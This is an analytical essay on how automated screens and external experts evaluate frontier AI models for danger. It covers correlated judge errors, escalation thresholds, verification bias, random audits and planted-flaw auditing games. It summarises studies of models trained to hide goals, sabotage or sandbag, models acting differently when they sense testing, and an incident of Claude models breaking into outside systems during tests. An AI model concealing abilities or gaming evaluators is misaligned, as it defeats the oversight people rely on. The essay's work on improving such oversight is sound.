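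*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an early large study, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

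These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they can't go directly into the covariance formula. Kim and colleagues also showed that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are after removing the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine judge models scored the answers of 39 models and gave higher marks to those more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. The relationship weakened but remained after the researchers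 controlled for the models' accuracy. An automated screen may therefore be too lenient towards models that resemble its judge.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) later measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven families judged the logical relationship between sentences in 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

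More accurate judges still made correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with trusted verdicts. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

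These correlations can go into the formula. When both sensitivities are 90%, c is 0.09 times the correlation.

| Correlation between the tiers' errors | Over-threshold models the cascade misses | Over-threshold models missed when either tier can hold a model back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.39, as among Kohli's judges | 15.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.56, as among Hossain and colleagues' judges | 14% | 6% |
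| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The middle rows are illustrations, since a screen and a team of experts may not be as alike as two language models. They show that a moderate correlation makes a backup four to six times less reliable than the product rule predicts. Even so, the backup misses fewer dangerous models than the cascade at every correlation below 1.

The experiment closest to a two-tier scheme also found that a second tier added little. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared cheap models that return only probabilities with language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. Both kinds marked work that people had already graded, such as chemistry answers and learners' essays. On the most confident mistakes of one cheap model, Jev, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

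Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated a scheme that kept the cheap model's confident verdicts and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, the scheme was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. The human grades followed conventions that the judges may not have known, so some of the shared mistakes could be differences in grading style. Like an escalation threshold, the scheme also leaves confident errors uncorrected.

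Agreement between the two tiers cannot show that they are free of shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that when models make the same internally consistent mistake, a checker has no contradiction to detect. If the screen and the experts both pass a dangerous model, their results look the same as they would for a harmless one.

### Repeating a test or changing it

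Statisticians have studied a similar problem in the inspection of manufactured goods. *Sampling Plans for Control-Inspection Schemes Under Independent and Dependent Sampling Designs* (Steland, 2014) considers solar panels delivered in batches. Inspectors sample each batch on delivery and, if they accept it, again after a period of use. Either inspection can reject the batch, so the second is a backup to the first.

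The probability that a batch passes both inspections is always the probability that it passes the first times the probability that it passes the second *given that it passed the first*. Suppose each inspection has a 31.6% chance of accepting a bad batch, called the *consumer's risk*. Together they accept only 10% of bad batches, provided the second still accepts 31.6% of the bad batches that passed the first. If the second inspection accepted exactly the same bad batches as the first, the combined risk would still be 31.6%. Adding a second inspection can also increase the chance of rejecting a good batch, called the *producer's risk*. Two independent inspections that each reject 5% of good batches would together reject nearly 10%.

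Steland shows that if inspectors measure the same panels again, the two sets of results are correlated, and the calculation for independent samples no longer works, however large the samples are. Steland's corrected formula includes this correlation, which inspectors can estimate by comparing each panel's first and second measurements. Measuring the same panels again can still be sensible because it saves money, but inspectors have to account for the correlation.

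If the developer's screen happened to use test cases on which a dangerous model behaves well, outside evaluators who rerun those cases will probably see the same good behavior. Fresh cases from the same population remove this source of shared error, but they don't correct errors that arise when both tiers prompt the model in the same ineffective way or score its answers with similar judges.

A different kind of judge can help, but only if it is accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, openly available ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% by themselves, because the small judges were wrong about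 a third of the time. External experts could offer accuracy and independence if they used methods the screen cannot, such as laboratory studies with novices or interviews with the developer's staff. As a backup to the screen, that would probably be a better use of their time than running more of the screen's tests.

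## Where should the escalation threshold be set?

Lowering the escalation threshold sends a greater number of dangerous models to the experts, along with more harmless ones. Whether the extra evaluations are worthwhile depends on how likely each one is to catch a dangerous model and how much harm that would prevent. When experts are scarce, it also depends on what else they could be examining.

### One model and no shortage of experts

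Suppose that a developer can always hire experts, and will release a model unless they find it dangerous. It should pay for an evaluation if:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the probability that the model is over-threshold, d is the probability that the evaluation catches an over-threshold model, L is the loss that catching it would avert, and C is the cost of the evaluation. If L is 100 times C and the evaluation catches 90% of over-threshold models, the developer should escalate any model whose p is above 1/(0.9 × 100), or about 1.1%.

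The loss should include harm to the public, which a developer may be tempted to leave out, and the cost should include more than the experts' fees. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) also counts interference with the developer's business as a cost, such as access to sensitive parts of a model or a disrupted release.

Doctors use similar reasoning. In Pauker and Kassirer's model, which *The threshold model revisited* summarises, a doctor treats a patient if the probability of disease is above the threshold at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. When an imperfect test is available, there are two thresholds, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. The doctor rules out the disease below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above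 the upper one.

A developer can also hold a model back without asking the experts. Suppose that wrongly holding back a harmless model costs ten times as much as an evaluation, and that experts wrongly flag 5% of harmless models. With the other figures unchanged, the developer should release models whose probability of being harmful is below about 1.7%, send those between 1.7% and 44% to the experts, and hold back the rest. Above 44%, the risk that the experts will miss a harmful model outweighs the benefit of releasing a harmless one.

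### From a probability to a score

The developer has to convert each screening score into a probability that the model is over-threshold. In the example of 200 releases, suppose that scores are normally distributed both among over-threshold models and among the rest, with the same standard deviation but a lower mean for the rest. For a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the two means must be about 2.56 standard deviations apart. To get the odds that a model is over-threshold, the developer then multiplies the base odds of 1:19 by how many times more common its score is among over-threshold models than among the rest.

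At the example's threshold, halfway between the centres, the score is equally common in both groups. A model that barely reaches it therefore has only a 5% chance of being over-threshold, the same as the base rate, although the average among all 28 flagged models is 32%. The 5% matters for setting the threshold because a small change would add or remove only models with scores near the threshold. Since 5% is well above 1.1%, a developer with unlimited access to experts should lower the threshold until the probability there falls to 1.1%. The developer would then escalate about 57 models, and the screen would have a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 25%.

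The same rule has a geometric form. As the threshold falls, the screen's sensitivity and false-positive rate both rise, and plotting one against the other traces a curve that gradually flattens. The best threshold is where the slope of that curve is:

slope = (1 − P)/P × C/(dL − C)

P is the base rate. The last fraction is the cost of evaluating a harmless model divided by the net gain from evaluating an over-threshold one. In the example, the slope is 19 × 1/89, or about 0.21. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile where the curve is steeper than this.

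Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, gives an equivalent condition for medical tests and warns against a popular shortcut, the Youden index, which selects the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate. The index implicitly weighs missed models against unnecessary evaluations, and that weighting changes with the base rate. At a base rate of 5%, using the index means valuing finding an over-threshold model 19 times as much as avoiding an unnecessary evaluation, whereas the figures above imply 89 times. The example's original threshold is the one the Youden index would select, which is why it is too high here.

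### A fixed number of slots

An evaluator with two or three teams cannot examine 57 models a year. When the number of evaluation slots is fixed, the evaluator uses the expected-loss rule to rank models. After setting aside any slots for random audits, it calculates p × d × L for each model, divides the result by the number of slots the model needs, and assigns slots to the highest-ranked models first.

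In the invented list below, losses are multiples of the cost of a one-slot evaluation, and experts catch 90% of models over the threshold. The open-weight model has a large loss because anyone could download its parameters, so its developer could not withdraw it after release.

| Release | Probability of being over-threshold | Loss | Slots needed | Expected loss averted per slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
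| New flagship | 30% | 100 | 1 | 27 |
| Open-weight model | 4% | 1,000 | 2 | 18 |
| Coding agent | 10% | 100 | 1 | 9 |
| Assistant for one company's staff | 15% | 50 | 1 | 6.75 |
| Routine update | 2% | 100 | 1 | 1.8 |

With three slots, the evaluator should examine the flagship and the open-weight model. A single threshold on the probability would have put the open-weight model fourth. Using one threshold for every model is right only if their losses, the resources needed to evaluate them and the chances of detection are similar. OpenAI's indicative thresholds vary by dangerous ability, which allows for some of these differences, but how a developer plans to release a model can matter as much as what the model can do. Filling slots in rank order can also leave one empty when the next model needs two, so comparing a few combinations directly is worthwhile when the list is short.

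If all 200 releases have the same loss and evaluation cost, the ranking follows the screen's scores, and the number of slots determines the threshold.

| Slots | Screen sensitivity | Over-threshold models the experts never see | Probability for a model at the threshold | Net value of one more slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97% | 0.3 | 1.1% | 0 |
| 28 | 90% | 1.0 | 5% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 84% | 1.6 | 9% | 7.5 |
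| 14 | 77% | 2.3 | 18% | 15 |

Halving the slots from 28 to 14 lowers sensitivity only from 90% to about 77%, because the evaluator drops the least suspicious models first. These figures depend on the assumed score distributions. If some dangerous models score no higher than harmless ones, extra slots near the threshold will find fewer dangerous models.

The last column shows the *shadow price* of a slot, which is the net benefit of having one more, in multiples of an evaluation's cost. With 28 slots, the next model in line has a 5% chance of being over-threshold. Evaluating it would avert an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 4.5, for a net benefit of 3.5, so a 29th evaluation would be worth up to 4.5 times the usual price. With only 14 slots, another would be worth about 16 times the usual price. The shadow price is also a standard for judging other uses of the experts' time. For example,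 giving one model a second slot makes sense only if the longer evaluation averts at least as much expected loss as examining the next model in the queue.

The ranking changes if the developer is willing to hold back unevaluated models. With the costs assumed earlier, about 8 of the 200 releases would score above the 44% mark, and 6 of those would be over-threshold. Holding back all 8 would free their evaluation slots for models with middling scores.

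### When the base rate changes

The probability that a score implies also depends on the base rate, which may rise quickly if a new training method makes a dangerous ability common. If the base rate doubled to 10%, the original escalation threshold would flag 36 models, 8 more than the experts could examine. Giving the 28 slots to the highest-scoring models would leave 3 of the 20 over-threshold models unexamined, a sensitivity of about 85%. The shadow price would rise from 3.5 to 15, the same increase as if the evaluator had lost half its slots.

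If the base rate fell to 1%, only about 20 models would be worth evaluating, and the other eight slots could go to different work. Smits gives a similar medical example in which a test has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the strictest of three thresholds is best in the group where 25% of people have the condition, and the middle one is best in the group where 75% do. An evaluator that copies a threshold from last year, or from another developer, therefore copies an assumption about how common dangerous models are.

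### Safety margins

Many developers set their thresholds below the level at which they think a model becomes dangerous. The gap, or *safety margin*, allows for measurement errors and for improvements to the model after the test.

Suppose that models become dangerous at a true score of 60, that measured scores vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 4 points, and that further training could add 6 points before the next test. A model with a true score of 54 at one test could reach 60 before the next. To have a 95% chance of flagging that model at the first test, the developer must set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below 54, at about 47.

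Adding a margin can count the same uncertainty twice. The probability p in the expected-loss rule should already reflect how noisy the score is, so a developer that estimates p well doesn't need a margin for measurement error. It still needs one for anything the estimate leaves out, such as abilities the testers failed to bring out or gains from later training.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, set a numerical margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Anthropic planned to test models at every fourfold increase and aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. If a model just missed triggering the tests, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next round and would still have to grow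 another 1.5-fold before the model became dangerous. Anthropic intended this extra room to let training continue safely during evaluations.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in the latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently exactly how large the buffer needed to be, although having one remained "an aspirational goal". Anthropic instead required informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's results, and a positive case that the model was far enough from the danger level. It kept the fourfold testing interval.

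The reason is credible, since a sixfold difference in computing power doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in an ability such as helping to make a weapon. But a margin is still needed, and whoever decides that a model is "far enough" from danger is choosing one without any longer giving outsiders a number to criticise.

The European code also leaves the size of the margin to developers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and allows for later gains in capability, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that stop working. Developers must describe their margins to the AI Office, which can then at least compare them.

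METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, would have them publish two scores for each danger. The first is an early warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that a model is safe, and the second is its best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. Publishing both shows the margin, which is the gap between them. METR leaves the numbers blank, but this format is better than a general promise of caution because outsiders could check both scores against later models.

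A lower threshold is useful only if the extra models it flags are followed up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which the developer assesses how close a model is to a critical level once it reaches an "alert threshold", but involves external experts only "as needed". A model that crosses this threshold may therefore get no outside scrutiny.

Margins also use up capacity. In the example, lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation would raise the number of flagged models from 28 to about 51, but on average fewer than one of the extra 23 would be over-threshold. With only 28 slots, the evaluator would examine the same 28 models as before. The margin would help only if the developer restricted the other 23 or found a cheaper way to check them. Mougan and colleagues suggest such intermediate tests. For cyberattacks, they would start by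 pointing the model to code containing planted flaws. Failing this easy test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, while passing it justifies a more realistic and expensive test.

### When more screening wastes capacity

The calculations so far assume that screening uses no resources, but it does in the workflow that Lin and Zhang modelled, where an automated judge checks AI-generated work before human reviewers do. A manager decides what share of the work the judge checks, aiming to complete as many tasks as possible. Work that the judge or a reviewer rejects goes back to the AI systems, which try again.

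In one of Lin and Zhang's examples, 30% of the work is wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of correct work and passes 20% of incorrect work. Using the judge raises the share of correct work among what reviewers see from 70% to 91%, and reviewers have 31% less to read for each piece produced. Lin and Zhang also show that a judge should never be used if the work it approves is correct no more often than unscreened work.

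Even an accurate judge is useful only while reviewers are scarce. In the example, all work should go through the judge when there are up to about six reviewers. From six to about seven, the judge is fully occupied and the surplus should go directly to reviewers. Beyond that, the AI systems become the bottleneck, because every wrong rejection makes them redo good work. The manager should then use the judge less, even though it has spare capacity, and stop using it once there are ten or more reviewers.

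Under the model's formulas, sending everything through the judge raises output from 42 to about 55 completed tasks per unit of time when there are six reviewers. With ten reviewers, running the judge at full capacity lowers output from 70 to about 64.

Which kind of judge is better also depends on whether reviewers or AI systems are scarce. When reviewers are scarce, Lin and Zhang would prioritise tasks on which the judge's approvals are most reliable, even if it rejects more good work. When AI systems are scarce, they would prioritise tasks on which the judge makes fewer wrong rejections. Between these extremes, a mix of both kinds of task can work better than either alone.

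The setting differs from external evaluation in important ways. Its reviewers see what the judge passes, while external experts see what the screen flags. Its reviewers also never make mistakes, and its objective counts completed tasks rather than harm averted. But false alarms create similar extra work in external evaluation when a developer adds needless safeguards to a harmless model and resubmits it for testing. The conclusion about abundant reviewers also holds, because experts with time to examine every release would catch fewer dangerous models if they examined only the flagged ones.

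### How much do uncertain estimates matter?

Nobody knows whether releasing a dangerous model would cost 100 times as much as an evaluation, or whether a particular model has a 4% chance of being over-threshold. Mougan and colleagues say that weighing an evaluation's information against its burden is an open challenge that requires value judgements. The formulas can still be useful if the decision stays the same across the plausible range of inputs, which an evaluator can test by varying the inputs.

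In the 200-release example, about 18 models are worth examining if the loss is 10 times the cost of an evaluation, 57 if it is 100 times, and about 122 if it is 1,000 times. But an evaluator with 28 slots should examine the same 28 models for any loss above about 22 times the cost, because the loss doesn't affect the models' order. Changing the base rate or the experts' detection rate for all models together doesn't affect it either.

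A developer deciding how many evaluations to buy needs to know more than which error is more important to avoid, as the range from 18 to 122 shows. Smits argues that knowing this is enough and that a precise cost ratio is unnecessary, which is closer to the truth for an evaluator whose slots are already fixed.

Rankings are less stable when losses differ between models. In the list of five releases, the first two choices stay the same if the flagship's probability is halved or if the experts' detection rate falls to 60% for every model. The choices are much more sensitive to the loss from the open-weight model, which is uncertain. If that loss were below about 440 instead of 1,000, the evaluator should use those two slots for the coding agent and the company assistant. The evaluator should therefore spend its time improving that estimate rather than the others.

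The size of the gap between two models' estimates also matters. Suppose that the estimates of loss averted per slot have independent errors, and that each is within a factor of three of the truth 90% of the time. If one model's estimate is three times another's, ranking it higher is correct about 88% of the time. If it is ten times the other's, the ranking is correct about 99% of the time. When two estimates are close, the ranking is little better than a guess, and an evaluator could reasonably choose between the models by lot.

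An error in the screen's sensitivity is harder to deal with, because it can conceal dangerous models at the bottom of the list. If the sensitivity were really 70% instead of 90%, 3 of the 174 unflagged models would be over-threshold, an average probability of 1.7%. Under the original rule, that is high enough to justify evaluating models that the screen had passed.

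## How can an evaluator find out what the screen misses?

If an evaluator examines only flagged models, it never sees the ones its screen missed, so it cannot tell whether the screen catches 90% of over-threshold models or 70%. Statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*, because the first test's result determines which cases are verified.

### Why the screen looks perfect

Suppose the experts in the 200-release example examine all 28 flagged models and no others, and assume for now that they make no mistakes. They find that 9 models are over the threshold and 19 are harmless. The screen had flagged every model in both groups.

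| | Among the 28 models examined | Among all 200 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Over-threshold models that the screen flags | 9 of 9 (100%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Other models that the screen flags | 19 of 19 (100%) | 19 of 190 (10%) |
| Flags that are correct | 9 of 28 (32%) | 9 of 28 (32%) |

The evaluator can accurately estimate only the share of flags that are correct, and even that depends on how it picks models. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that, for medical tests, the estimate of this share is unbiased if the screening result alone decides who gets the definitive test, but not if doctors also act on other information about the patient. A developer that sent experts only the flagged models that most worried its staff would probably overstate how often its flags are correct.

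If the screen's sensitivity were really 70%, the experts would find 7 over-threshold models instead of 9, and the apparent sensitivity would still be 100%. The evaluator might conclude that dangerous models had become rarer.

Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, correcting for this bias lowered the estimated sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86%.

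### Correcting the estimate

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It requires the evaluator to examine at least some of the cases that the screen passed:

corrected sensitivity = (D₁/f₁) / (D₁/f₁ + D₀/f₀)

D₁ is the number of over-threshold models that experts find among the flagged models, and f₁ is the share of flagged models they examine. D₀ and f₀ are the same quantities for the models the screen passed. If the experts examine no passed models, f₀ is zero and the formula is undefined.

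Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and doctors biopsy 75 of these and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find 5 cancers. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%. But the 5 cancers came from a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so they represent about 50. The 50 cancers came from three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans, so they represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

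The same calculation works with *inverse-probability weights*, which count each examined model as 1 divided by its chance of being examined. If experts examine every flagged model and a random quarter of the 172 passed ones, each flagged model counts once and each audited model counts four times. The weights can vary from model to model, so an evaluator can audit some kinds of model more heavily than others.

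Both methods assume that, among models with the same screening result, the choice of which to examine is unrelated to whether they are dangerous. Doctors can rarely be sure of this, because they tend to order biopsies for patients who seem ill. An evaluator can make it true with a *random audit*, an external evaluation of models chosen at random from those the screen passed.

Neither method works well when misses are rare. If the doctors in Cronin and Vickers' example had found 2 cancers among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% if they had found 1, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

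The invented releases have the same problem. An audit of a quarter of the passed models has a one-in-four chance of including the one dangerous model among them. If it does, the evaluator estimates that the screen missed four models and that its sensitivity is 69%. If it doesn't, the evaluator estimates no misses and a sensitivity of 100%. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but in any single year it is either too high or too low.

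### What random audits can establish

Small audits will rarely find a miss. If experts audit 4 of the 172 passed models, the chance that they include the dangerous one is 4/172, or 2.3%. At that rate, they would find a missed model about once every 43 years.

Random audits that find no over-threshold models limit how many the screen could have passed. If 5% of a large population of passed models were over-threshold, the probability that 59 random audits would include none of them is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 clean audits give 95% confidence that the share is below 5%. Fewer audits are needed when the population is small, because each one removes a model from those still in doubt; 48 are enough for the 172 passed models.

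A 5% limit still allows for up to 8.6 dangerous models among the 172, almost as many as the 9 over-threshold models the screen flagged. The table uses those 9 to show what an evaluator could conclude about the screen's sensitivity from clean audits.

| Clean audits | Most over-threshold models that could remain among the 172 | Lowest sensitivity consistent with this |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89 | 9% |
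| 20 | 22 | 29% |
| 48 | 8 | 53% |
| 108 | 2 | 82% |

At 20 business days each, 48 audits would take 960 team-days, compared with 560 for examining all the flagged models. The audits would also rarely all come back clean, because experts who wrongly flag 5% of harmless models would raise two or three false alarms in 48 audits. Each alarm would need a second examination before the evaluator counted it as a miss.

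Random audits of passed models are worthwhile because they can reveal an error in the screen's assumed sensitivity, which would affect every other decision about the threshold. The dangerous models they catch don't justify their cost. If releasing a dangerous model costs 100 times as much as an evaluation, auditing one passed model averts an expected loss of about half the audit's cost.

Developers can get this information much sooner by pooling their audits. One developer auditing four models a year would need 15 years to complete 59 audits, but 15 such developers could complete them in one year. They would have to choose their models at random, agree on what counts as over-threshold, and share the results, including unwelcome ones.

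The pooled result would put an upper bound only on the average share of dangerous models among those that passed, across all the developers. Four clean audits at one company cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that half of the models its screen passed are dangerous. Pooling audits over time assumes that the screen and the models stay much the same, which is hard to believe over 15 years when developers replace their models within months. An evaluator should therefore pool across developers with similar screens before relying on old audits.

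### Looking where misses are likely

An evaluator can audit models that scored just below the threshold. With the score distributions assumed earlier, the 29 highest-scoring models below the threshold would include the missed one about 70% of the time, compared with 17% for 29 random audits. But if the screen fails to elicit an ability at all, the model may score near the bottom, and audits near the threshold would miss it.

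An evaluator can allow for this by auditing a larger share of the models near the threshold than of the rest. It might audit half of the 28 closest models and one in twelve of the other 144, for a total of 26 audits. These would include the missed model about 37% of the time, compared with 15% if all 26 were chosen at random from the full set. The evaluator could still estimate the total number of misses by counting each dangerous model found in the first group as 2 and each one found in the second as 12.

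Another option is to run a second automated screen and audit the models on which the two disagree. If the second screen is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it would flag about 18 of the 172 models that the first screen passed, with a 90% chance of catching the missed model. If it missed the same model as the first screen, all 17 or so of the models it flagged would be harmless. The correction also applies to this design. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies it to three screening tests at once, using the results of verified patients to estimate how many unverified ones have the disease. The evaluator still has to audit some models on which the screens agree to learn about dangerous models that both pass.

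In 2026, a second look with a different method found an incident that an automated search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The agent found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the overlooked transcripts.

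Anthropic then ran a two-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is reassuring but weak evidence that the scan catches most such incidents, because a scan that caught only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time. The evidence is also weaker because Anthropic already knew about the four when it ran the scan. A better test would be to review a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag.

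### Planting flaws to test the screen

An evaluator can also build models with a known flaw and see whether the screen flags them. Researchers call these exercises auditing games when the people searching don't know which models have the flaw. This avoids the main difficulty of random audits, because the evaluator can make as many dangerous models as its budget allows. If the screen flagged 18 of 20, its estimated sensitivity to that kind of flaw would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%.

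The evaluator could then estimate how many over-threshold models the screen has missed without auditing any passed models. If the screen catches 90% of planted flaws and has flagged 9 over-threshold models, there are probably about 10 in all. But if it catches only 60% of natural flaws, there are about 15, and it has missed 6. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones.

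Detection rates in recent exercises vary widely. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator uncovered a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when many investigators worked in parallel and combined their findings. Another agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although people had to review its many transcripts.

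Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best extra tool. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers had trained the model. How researchers plant the flaws can therefore more than halve a screen's measured sensitivity.

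Screens can also lose evidence they have already collected. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an automated auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. It produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them. A screen that escalates models on their average score could miss sabotage in the same way, and having someone read the highest-scoring transcripts would be a quick remedy. This was an easy test, however, because the saboteurs did not try to hide.

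In one study, people did badly at telling which models were hiding their abilities. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, which is called sandbagging, and another team tried to identify them. With 160 person-hours, the second team classified only one of five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

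The highest detection rates come from simpler tasks. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that a language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%) on models that predict medical outcomes. The 95% interval is 80% to 99% because the runs covered only 24 flawed models and repeated runs on the same model always agreed. The auditor missed the smallest planted reversal every time. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on logs that people had already labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cheating on tasks and about 80% of sandbagging. Hall and Thompson consider such auditors more useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is than for catching every case.

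A model may also fail to show the flaw planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only 7 passed. If a screen had cleared the other 6, counting them as misses could have made the screen look worse than it was.

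Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave traces that make a flaw easier to find, while Taylor and colleagues suggest that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to detect than those that learn to by accident. An evaluator should plant several kinds of flaw, including small ones, and report the detection rate for each. Including harmless models, as Treutlein and colleagues did, also shows how many false alarms the screen raises.

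### Misses that the experts share

All these audits count a miss only if the experts recognise it. If the experts overlook the same models as the screen, auditing all 172 passed models would find no misses, and the screen would again appear to have 100% sensitivity.

This raises the number of audits required. In a large population, bounding the share at 5% takes 66 clean audits instead of 59 if the experts catch 90% of the dangerous models the screen missed, and 119 if they catch only half. An evaluator could estimate this detection rate by giving the experts planted models that the screen had already missed. Their detection rate on flagged models is a poor substitute, because those models may be easier to recognise.

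External checks are most likely to share the screen's blind spots when they rely on the developer's evidence, as METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked solely from the company's internal report.

Deeper access to the models would help. In the sandbagging exercise, questioning the models and reading their answers mostly failed, but retraining them on a single correct example restored their full performance. Retraining also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that the promising methods need more access than external evaluators often get.

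### Should evaluators sample ordinary use?

The screen and the experts may also miss the same problems because the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models adapt to the person they believe they are talking to. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not.

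Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, concludes that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and need to sample a model when it does not detect that they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced by having people review random interactions, which he told Krywko "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

Steinhardt's objection is strong for dangerous capabilities. A model that can help build a weapon may show no sign of it in a million ordinary conversations because nobody has asked for that help, and by the time someone does, the developer has released the model. Chiodo's argument is stronger for behaviour that a model shows only when it detects no sign of testing, since more tests of the same kind may never reveal that behaviour.

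Sampling also requires trustworthy records. Gans and Holden (2026) show in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that rare random audits can deter AI agents from misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agents cannot learn in advance which cases the auditor will pick.

Developers could get earlier warning by sampling their own employees' use of a model before its release. Transluce's finding suggests this sample could mislead them, because a model that is more cautious with employees would look safer in their conversations than in the public's.

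## How does acceptance sampling fix the number of external tests?

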